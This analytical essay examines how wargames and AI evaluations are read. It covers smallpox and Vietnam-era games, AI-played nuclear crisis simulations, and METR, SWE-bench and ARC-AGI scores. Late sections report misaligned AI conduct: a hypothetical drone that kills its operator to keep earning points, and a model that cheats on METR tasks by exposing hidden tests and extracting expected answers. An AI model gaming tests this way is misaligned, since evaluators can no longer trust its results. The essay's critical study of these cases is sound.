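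In late 2002 the US government adopted a voluntary plan to vaccinate 10.5 million people against smallpox in phases. Scientific American wrote that the plan was "partly based on mock scenarios and mathematical models", and called Dark Winter the gravest of the scenarios. The magazine is well informed, but confirming its claim would take a planning paper that cites the exercise, or an official who explains what it changed. The attacks of 11 September, the anthrax letters and the approach of war with Iraq all came between the exercise and the plan, and any of them could have made officials worry about smallpox. *Smallpox Basics*, a set of teaching slides from LSU Law Center, offers some evidence against the exercise's influence. It says that federal policy assumed a low transmission rate and Dark Winter a high one. The exercise may have helped to put smallpox on the agenda, but the planners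 apparently did not adopt its transmission rate, which was its most important number.

The smallpox vaccine itself injures and occasionally kills, so the decision to vaccinate people before an attack also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a programme would cause 20 deaths. If it would save 100,000 lives in an attack, it is worthwhile on deaths alone when the chance of an attack exceeds one in 5,000. If it would save only 1,000 lives, the chance must exceed one in 50. Dark Winter provided no evidence about that chance, because its designers had written the attack into the script. Its evidence about confused authority and scarce vaccine is much more useful, because officials can check laws and vaccine stocks without knowing how fast smallpox spreads.

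### "Only a game"

Schneider and Ganz think games are likely to be "ignored, suppressed, or discredited" when they conflict with what leaders want. Officials can use games selectively without being dishonest. Suppose a plan succeeds in three games out of ten. An official accepts the three successes and examines the seven failures closely. Every game has faults, so he finds one in each. He can then report, without misdescribing any single game, that every sound game supported the plan. In 2002 Joint Forces Command claimed to have validated concepts in an exercise, though its own staff had scripted the ending. A failure scripted the same way would surely have drawn more scrutiny.

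Critics of a plan can be just as selective. Ball accepted a game decided by umpires' opinions when its result counted against bombing. He might have asked whether he would have accepted one in which the same umpires ruled that Hanoi gave up, and LeMay could have asked whether he would have complained about a game that gave airpower too much weight. Someone who would drop an objection to a game if its result were reversed is probably objecting to the result rather than the method.

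Getting decision-makers to play is a popular remedy. Rubel (2019), in *The Medium Is the Message*, argues that sponsors who only read the report miss most of a game's effect, and he names three admirals who took part in games and then acted on what they had learned. One came out of a game about a small warship with a new concept for spreading weapons across the fleet. But SIGMA is a serious counterexample, because LeMay and Bundy played and still rejected the results. Playing may help people with an open question more than those already committed to an answer.

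### The games that came true

The famous cases can make wargames seem better at prediction than they are. Kempster's (1985) headline was *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, and the Hoover Institution says the SIGMA games "accurately predicted the dates" on which the bombing began and Marines landed at Da Nang. But designers or players choose the dates in a game, and some of these players were helping to plan the real war. They could easily have used the same timetable for both.

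The Japanese game of 1941 looks far less prophetic when the comparison includes everything that happened in it.

| In the game | In the war |
|---|---|
| Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies in November 1941 and attacked the Philippines on 20 December | Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines first, in early December, and the Indies afterwards |
| Raids burned 32,000 houses in Tokyo by March 1942 | A small raid came in April 1942, and mass destruction in 1945 |
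| Japan won a great naval battle in 1942 | Japan lost four carriers at Midway in June 1942 |
| Japan decided to attack the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union attacked Japan in August 1945 |
| American submarines and shortages of supplies weakened Japan | They did |

The last row contains the insight worth keeping, and it depended on economics more than on foresight about events.

Games that turned out wrong seldom get headlines. Brookings' *Lesson from a Future War with Iraq* describes a game in which an American-led force of nearly 300,000 defeated Saddam Hussein while Iraq fired missiles at Israel, stirred up chaos in Jordan and encouraged fighting between Kurds and Turks. Iraq did none of these things on such a scale in 2003. The game may still have been useful, since planners have to prepare for things an enemy could do but doesn't. Hardly anyone mentions it, though, because it can't be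 cited as a successful prediction, as Desert Crossing is.

Admiral Nimitz's claim that players in the Naval War College's games had foreseen everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose officers play 300 games, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a striking event that later occurs. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, even if none of the officers has any foresight. To test Nimitz's claim, a historian would also have to count the game events that never happened in the war and the war events that appeared in no game. Japan's long-range torpedo was missing from the games, as the college's 1936 rules show.

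The college's prewar games are better defended as practice than as prediction. In Rubel's account, they were valuable because officers could try out ideas against thinking opponents without fear of embarrassment, and the fleet then tested some of those ideas at sea. An officer trained this way may meet a new situation calmly because she has handled many others, and Nimitz may have meant little more than that.

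### Writing the decision down

A decision-maker can guard against both permission and dismissal by writing two short documents, one before play and one after. The first says what each result would change. The island's minister might write this before the games with telephone lines:

| Result | What I will do | What I need besides the games |
|---|---|---|
| The defenders hold the port in at least seven of ten games | Order the lines | Trials under shellfire, and the price of a second relay |
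| They hold it in four to six | Pay for more games with new teams | Nothing further |
| They hold it in three or fewer | Suspend the launcher order and review the port's defences | A check that the rules for fighting in the port are fair |
| Any of these | Keep the relief force | A separate study, since no game leaves it out |

She should also list the faults that would make her disregard a game, such as a computer failure or a team that had seen the enemy's orders, and apply the list to victories as well as defeats. Someone outside her department should keep a dated copy of the list.

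After play, the minister records what she decided and why, including which of the five premises other evidence supports. She may depart from her table, because games reveal things nobody thought of, and following it regardless would be treating the result as permission to act. Good reasons for departing include a new price, a field trial, a fault on her list or a change in the enemy's forces, but not the objection that it was only a game. The record should go into the war plan's file, where the next commander's staff will find it, with a review date.

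Her entry could be as short as this:

> The defenders held the port in nine of ten games, which met my condition for ordering the lines. I have ordered them for only half the batteries, because shellfire cut one line in three during trials. The rest will get a second relay. I rejected the proposal to cancel the relief force, because it was due to arrive in every game. The general disagrees, and I have attached his reasons. We will review this after the spring trials.

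## Checking a headline against the study: nuclear crisis games played by AI models

A minister who commissions a game can ask for its records, but most other people learn about it from a headline. In February 2026, several headlines reported that AI models had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The figure came from a study by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, in which AI models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. His paper had not been peer reviewed, but it includes the rules, scenario briefings and tables of results, so readers can check most of the press coverage against it.

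### How the games worked

Three language models played the games: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Payne loosely based the two fictional states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army.

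On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's action until both had chosen. Payne (2026) explains in his blog post *Shall we play a game?* that he wanted to learn both what the models did and why.

The models picked each action from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and ten were nuclear. The models saw a description of each option but not the value the computer gave it. All-out conventional war had a value of 100, and the nuclear options had higher values.

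| Value | Option | Does it include a nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | No |
| 175 | Nuclear posturing | No |
| 250 | Nuclear demonstration | No, only a test explosion |
| 350 | Nuclear threat | No |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Yes |
| 575 | Escalatory nuclear action | Yes |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Yes |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | No, it threatens cities |
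| 950 | Final nuclear warning | No |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Yes |

Each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two options' values. A five-point lead in territory won the game. Twelve games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. The other nine could last up to 40 turns.

These rules rewarded escalation. Any two conventional moves differed by at most 97 points, but a single tactical nuclear strike exceeded even all-out conventional war by 350. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a side that launched it alone could win. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the rules did not reward a side for keeping its cities intact, which is the main reason a real leader might accept a loss.

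Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and several other reports emphasized that the models never chose any of the eight available concessions. That is accurate, but under the game's rules a player who conceded lost territory unless the opponent conceded even more. The briefings also discouraged restraint. One included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another mentioned the nuclear taboo, then added that with the nation's survival at stake "all options must be considered". Human officers with the same briefings and victory conditions might also have used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether the models were more willing to use them than people would have been.

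### Two different 95 per cents

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same figure for two different claims. The headline applies it to signalling, which starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". Further down, the release quotes Payne as saying that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons. The release also describes tactical use as "less common" than threats, so one number may have been attached to both claims by mistake.

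A table in the paper helps to sort this out. It gives percentages for each model, based on 14 appearances: 12 games against the other models, plus both sides of the game it played against itself. Converted into counts, the results are:

| Highest level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances | 14 | 14 | 14 | 42 |
| 125 or more (signalling) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 |
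| 450 or more ("tactical use") | 12 | 11 | 9 | 32 |
| 850 or more ("strategic threat") | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| 1000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only one of the 42 players never signalled, so both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) and at least one side signalled in every game. The university's headline omits that both sides signalled. Panda and Reddie, who criticise the press coverage, make a similar slip when they write that at least one side signalled in 95 per cent of games.

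The table records tactical nuclear use in 32 of 42 player appearances, or 76 per cent. The rate per game should be higher because each game has two players who might use tactical nuclear weapons. If each player had an independent 76 per cent chance of doing so, at least one would in about 94 per cent of games (1 − 0.24²). The two figures are therefore compatible.

The table can't confirm the 95 per cent, though. Ten appearances stayed below 450. Two were in the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. If the other eight all faced opponents that reached 450, then 20 games saw tactical use, which gives Payne's 95 per cent, the highest figure the table allows. If the eight faced one another in four games, only 16 games did, or 76 per cent.

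Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* and HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* both give the count as 20 of 21 matches. HotHardware also reports that the code and game data are public, so anyone can check. A check would be worthwhile because some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In one passage Payne describes 12 comeback victories as 35 per cent of games, which implies about 34 games, but a nearby table lists eight in 21 games. Some of his figures may come from an earlier or larger set of games.

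Journalists also confused the share of games with the share of players. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical nuclear use in about 75 per cent of games and strategic threats in about half. Payne's figures for games are 95 per cent for tactical use and 76 per cent for strategic threats. The article's numbers are close to the shares counted by each player's appearance in a game, which are 76 per cent for tactical use and 43 per cent for strategic threats.

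OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the opposite mistake. It reports that leading models "chose to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated geopolitical conflict scenarios". Readers would naturally take this to mean each model did so almost every time, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 64 per cent of its appearances. The database carries a warning that its entries do not represent the OECD's official views.

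### What counts as nuclear use

Even if 20 games is the right count, some may not have included a nuclear attack. Payne counts anything at 450 or above as tactical use, but the options at 850 and 950 are only threats. A model that jumped from conventional war to threatening the enemy's cities would be counted as using nuclear weapons without having fired one.

According to an appendix, models made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Real strikes may have followed in some of those games. If none did, and the threats came in three different games, the number of games with a nuclear attack would fall from 20 to 17, or 81 per cent of all games.

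The rules also included accidents, which could turn a nuclear threat at 350 into a strike at 450. The table counts accidents at the top of the ladder, so it may also count them at 450. If so, a player who chose only to make a threat could appear in the table as having launched a strike.

Nuclear use looks much rarer as a share of all moves. Payne lists 28 turns on which a model chose 450 or more and the game then continued. Even if both players had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 choices, or 11 per cent. The result still isn't reassuring, because one nuclear strike in a real crisis would be a disaster, but the models did not use nuclear weapons at every opportunity.

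An accurate headline would read, "In a simulation that rewarded escalation, at least one of two AI leaders nearly always reached the level of a nuclear strike or a threat against cities."

The claim that nuclear threats "rarely deterred" has a similar problem. In the paper, opponents backed down after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear moves, including mere signals. For moves at 450 or more, Payne gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another; the lower figure is four cases in 28, and five would make it 18 per cent. His blog post applies the 25 per cent figure to tactical use, and Axios applies it to cases in which an enemy "used nuclear weapons". Without a comparable figure for conventional moves, none of these percentages shows that the nuclear moves failed. If opponents backed down after only 10 per cent of conventional moves, nuclear moves would have worked better.

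### The 86 per cent

The press misreported another figure more badly. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs reports unintended escalation in 86 per cent of simulations and explains that the AIs "chose actions that exceeded what their own reasoning described as appropriate". Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* attributes the same figure to "miscalculations". Both accounts blame the models for escalation that the computer imposed on them.

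Payne built accidents into the rules. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, the computer could replace it with an option one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The computer told the model that the change was an accident, but showed its opponent only the higher move. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games (86 per cent).

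Payne counted 268 nuclear moves, or about 13 per game. A reader can use that rate to estimate how many games would contain an accident under this rule.

| Chance of an accident per nuclear move | Chance of at least one accident in 13 moves |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 88 per cent |

The estimate is rough because some games were much longer than others and the 268 moves exclude those on the last turn, but 86 per cent is within the range that the rule alone would produce. The models influenced the figure only through how often they made nuclear moves and how risky they judged the situation to be. Using it to judge the models would be like judging missile crews in the island game by the number of misfires when umpires decided each misfire by rolling a die.

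Payne's wording may have made the mistake easier. His main text describes an accident as "an escalation above that intended by the actors" where it gives the 86 per cent figure. Other passages attribute accidents to the simulation, but the probabilities and the size of the jumps appear only in the appendices.

The accident rule matters most for all-out nuclear war (1000), which the table records for three players. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 never chose it. It chose the final warning (950) in one game and the expanded campaign (725) in another, and the computer raised both to 1000. The rise from 725 required a jump of three steps, the largest possible, which had at most a 5 per cent chance if jumps of one, two and three steps were equally likely.

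Payne explains this several times, but he still writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, and in the main text that it "proved willing to reach 1000". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the second claim and points out that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 never had a turn to respond to the accident. Live Science makes the opposite error, reporting that no model chose all-out war voluntarily. Payne's blog post correctly reports a couple of accidents and one deliberate choice.

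The accidents did produce some evidence about the models. Payne suggested in the prompts that a player might want to tell its opponent about an accident, but no model did. The models also treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this an error of attribution, which seems a little harsh, because the models had no way to tell an accident from a choice.

### The rules or the models

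Payne argues that deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour dramatically. It reached 450 in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight under deadlines. Luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The deadlines might not be the cause, however, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games concerned nervous allies and shifts in power between states. The deadline games involved a race for minerals, an expected first strike, a plot to overthrow the government and a military standoff. In two of the deadline games, the briefing put national survival at stake.

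Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two causes. He also says that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. That supports his explanation, although those rounds seem to fall outside the 21 games. Playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would test this properly.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game whose results suggest that escalation comes from the rules instead. They had expected escalation because of experiments by Payne and by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. They had AI models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and let the models write their own moves rather than choose from a menu.

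In the first version the players also set their own goals, and they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second version League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

League and Dawson suggest that AI escalation comes from a game's objectives and not from the models' dispositions, but they say their three cases, with only a few runs each, can't distinguish between the explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the free choice of moves and the lack of set goals, and they don't know which mattered. If Red still had its new weapons in the third version, those may have contributed too.

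Payne's results suggest that objectives alone don't explain how the models played. In his alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a 16-turn game, while GPT-5.2, playing itself, stayed at 125 or below for 40 turns. The rules were the same, so the choice of model must matter too. GPT-5.2 also played differently in different scenarios, which suggests that the situation affects how at least one model plays.

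An experiment could separate these causes. Each of the three models would play the same crisis many times in each of four versions, with or without an explicit objective and with either a menu of moves or free moves. If the models escalated more when given an objective, whether or not they had a menu, League and Dawson would probably be right about the objective. If one model escalated more than another in all four versions, its training would be a likely cause.

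### Evidence about models or about people

Panda and Reddie think it is a "category error" to treat a game played only by AI models as a wargame. Such a game can't supply the professional knowledge, habits and attitudes to risk that human players develop over their careers, or their explanations, in the discussion afterwards, of what they were thinking. Panda and Reddie also reject two popular conclusions from Payne's study: that AI will necessarily create new routes to nuclear war if armed forces adopt it, and that AI players will revolutionise wargaming by exploring strategy cheaply.

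They also doubt that the escalation is surprising, because the models learned from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve at length but contains little about ending a war after limited nuclear use. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it. It also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 was so much more restrained than Claude in open-ended games, since both models presumably learned from much of the same literature. Payne suspects the difference comes from a later stage of training, in which human ratings reward the answers people prefer, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's methods.

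Payne accepts more of this criticism than the headlines suggest. He writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that they are useful for studying human strategy only if researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. If researchers can do that, models could play thousands of games across many kinds of crisis, which would be impossible with senior officials. He also wants to understand how models behave before governments rely on them for advice. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who thinks military planners may have stronger reasons to rely on AI when they have very little time. If he is right, GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines deserves more study, whether or not people behave the same way.

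The models' explanations of their moves also need careful reading. The three models wrote more than 750,000 words of reasoning, and Payne made them write their assessments before choosing an action. That order doesn't show that the reasoning caused the choice. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its losing position accurately and then did little about it. The models may also have played differently because they recognised that they were being tested.

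Payne's study doesn't compare models with people, which is the obvious next step. According to Axios, the Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran simulated wargames in 2024 with earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude and with Meta's Llama-2 Chat. Rivera's work on escalation dates from the same year. Max Lamparth, one of Rivera's co-authors, also led a study that compared language models with human experts in a wargame and found differences in their behaviour. Those models are now far out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, and Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon as well. Lamparth's method is still useful for adding the human comparison that Payne's study lacks.

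*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes other AI-played simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and decisive victories were rare. In Payne's study, by contrast, 19 of 21 games ended in a knockout. The victory rules may explain much of this, since his games stopped as soon as one side led by five points. The RUSI analyst adds that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led to similar conclusions, which gives the simulation results some support, but less than independent work would.

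Mixed games avoid part of Panda and Reddie's objection because they include human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes open-ended wargames in which people play alongside or against characters run by a language model. The organisers use the games to study how people and AI work together in intelligence. Such a game could show whether an analyst accepts bad advice from a model, which neither an all-human game nor Payne's tournament can do.

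A government that wanted to use a model in a real crisis would need much more evidence than any of these games provides. In a position paper, Glenn Matlin calls for an auditable safety case, a structured argument, with evidence outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The island ministry's stated use might be advising the general during a blockade. The case would have to name the exact version of the model and include its results under different deadlines and objectives, alongside those of human officers given the same briefings. Payne's study is a good enough reason to test the model under time pressure before using it, but it would not settle whether the ministry should use it.

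### The drone simulation that nobody ran

Payne's games took place and left records that his critics can use, unlike the drone simulation that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, described at a London conference in May 2023. In Hamilton's story, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles, but a human operator sometimes forbade a strike, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

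The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a summary of Hamilton's remarks. News outlets around the world then reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a military simulation. The Air Force replied that it had run no such simulation. Hamilton then told the society he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see this.

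Hamilton may be right that the scenario is plausible. If a system earns points only for destroyed targets, its score rises when nobody can forbid a strike, much as the score in Payne's games rose with escalation. The story can support an argument about badly designed scoring rules, but not a claim about what an AI drone did. A reporter who had asked Hamilton when the simulation took place, which software it used and how many times it had run would probably have found that out before publishing.

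## Reading a high score on an AI capability evaluation

Hamilton's drone simulation never ran, but AI capability evaluations do, and testers often publish their methods with the scores. Readers usually go wrong later, when they turn a score into a claim about what a model can do. The island ministry's AI tool, for instance, identified the ships correctly in 184 of 200 archived pictures. Before an official announces that it "recognises enemy ships", someone should check five things:

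1. The tasks: which pictures did the testers choose, and had they labelled them correctly?
2. The harness: did the tool have the same software and settings in the test as it will have with the crews?
3. The scoring rule: what counted as a correct answer, and who or what decided?
4. The human comparison: if the tool "beat" people, who were they, and what did they have to work with?
5. The distance to real work: what do the crews have to do that the test left out?

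### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score that looks simple can depend on all five. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports how long a task each model can handle. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

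Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and they fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

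p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, whatever β is. Turning the formula round gives the task length for any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

As an illustration, suppose that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose early version METR added to its chart in May 2026, has time horizons of 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent. These two values determine the whole curve, since 3.1 = 16 × (1/4)^(1/β) gives a β of about 0.84.

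| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91 per cent |
| 3.1 hours | 80 per cent |
| 8 hours | 64 per cent |
| 16 hours | 50 per cent |
| 64 hours | 24 per cent |

The 16-hour figure was a lower bound, because METR considers estimates above that unreliable with its current tasks. If the true horizon were 32 hours and the 80 per cent point stayed at 3.1 hours, predicted success on one-hour tasks would hardly change, at 89 per cent, but on 64-hour tasks it would rise from 24 to 40 per cent. No task in METR's collection takes longer than 30 hours, so both figures for 64-hour tasks are extrapolations.

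### Why 16 hours does not mean 16 hours unattended

The hours in a model's time horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person. Readers often take a 16-hour horizon to mean that the model can work alone for 16 hours, an interpretation METR rejects in its FAQ. A model that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person, and its own working time isn't used to calculate the horizon.

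The ministry also shouldn't hand over every job shorter than 16 hours. If a model succeeds on 91 per cent of one-hour jobs and its failures are independent, it has about a 16 per cent chance of getting 20 of them all right. But its failures may not be independent. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not have helped on the tasks it always failed.

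METR (2026) notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. The formula for the illustrative Mythos curve gives a 98 per cent success rate for tasks of about ten minutes. This figure is also unreliable, because the collection has too few tasks to measure such high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

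### A score can change when the tasks do

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed some of the old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models hadn't changed, and METR attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the other 26 take. The critique *How to game the METR plot* found that the original collection also had few tasks in the range that mattered most in 2025, with only 14 between one and four hours long.

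A few tasks can change a leading model's score substantially. When METR (2026) excluded publicly available tasks, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to about seven. METR suspects that the model was very good at a handful of machine-learning tasks. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on them.

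A model's measured horizon can also shorten when its performance improves. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve and pushing its midpoint outwards. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the model's 50 per cent horizon by a factor of about 1.5, so a 10 per cent difference between two models' horizons means little.

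### Tests that reject correct answers

Tasks can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding ability, consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the unfixed code, then writes a fix. Hidden tests determine whether the fix works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function name that wasn't in the description. In another, the tests checked for three repairs, but the description included only one.

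The engineers found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, so it would be wrong to quote this as "59 per cent of the benchmark is broken". If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. That slowdown could have happened because the test was running out of solvable problems, even if models were still improving.

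Other faults raise scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that its models and those of Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The audit could also have missed many tests that accept bad fixes, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Some of the tasks' tests were too strict, and others passed incomplete fixes.

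The best score on those tasks was 80.3 per cent, or about 587 passes. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 passes came from broken tasks. A model might pass a broken task with an incomplete fix, by guessing an unstated requirement or by remembering the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

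OpenAI competes on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones people trust, but it published examples that outsiders can check. The research group Epoch AI has also labelled the older test "Flawed". According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group runs 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. The same model may therefore score differently in January and March.

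### One model, two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal, and scores more for using fewer actions. ARC Prize, which built the test, gives the results at several levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

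| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| High | 54.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Low | 17.5 per cent | 98.0 per cent |
| None | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The ministry should care most about the harness that resembles the software its crews will use.

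The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that same harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

A harness can also make a model look worse than it is. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but it gives a specific explanation for the difference. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so Sol repeatedly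 had to work out the game again.

The Next Web's headline goes too far. Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's experiment and scored 38.3 per cent, so the harness probably doesn't explain all of Astra's 99.9 per cent. The harness's exact contribution is hard to calculate because Sol played the public games, while Astra's headline scores come from a different set.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

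The scoring rule made an even bigger difference when METR (2026) measured Sol's time horizon. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

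| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same set of attempts can produce three different scores, depending on how the testers treat cheating. Suppose a model tries a 12-hour task ten times, solves it honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the testers count the cheating attempts as failures, 57 per cent if they discard them and 70 per cent if they count them as successes.

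Each of these treatments affects the estimate. Counting the cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly, which nobody knows, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

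METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, is therefore accurate, but a headline giving Sol a 270-hour horizon would not have been. METR still concluded, from scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. Anyone who doubts that conclusion would need to examine those scores and the trend rather than the 11.3 hours.

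METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When another AI marks the work

Hidden tests can check code, but they can't show whether a report is persuasive or a plan is sensible, so developers often have another AI model judge such work. In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein (2026) treats the judge as a kind of wargame umpire and asks how much freedom it should have.

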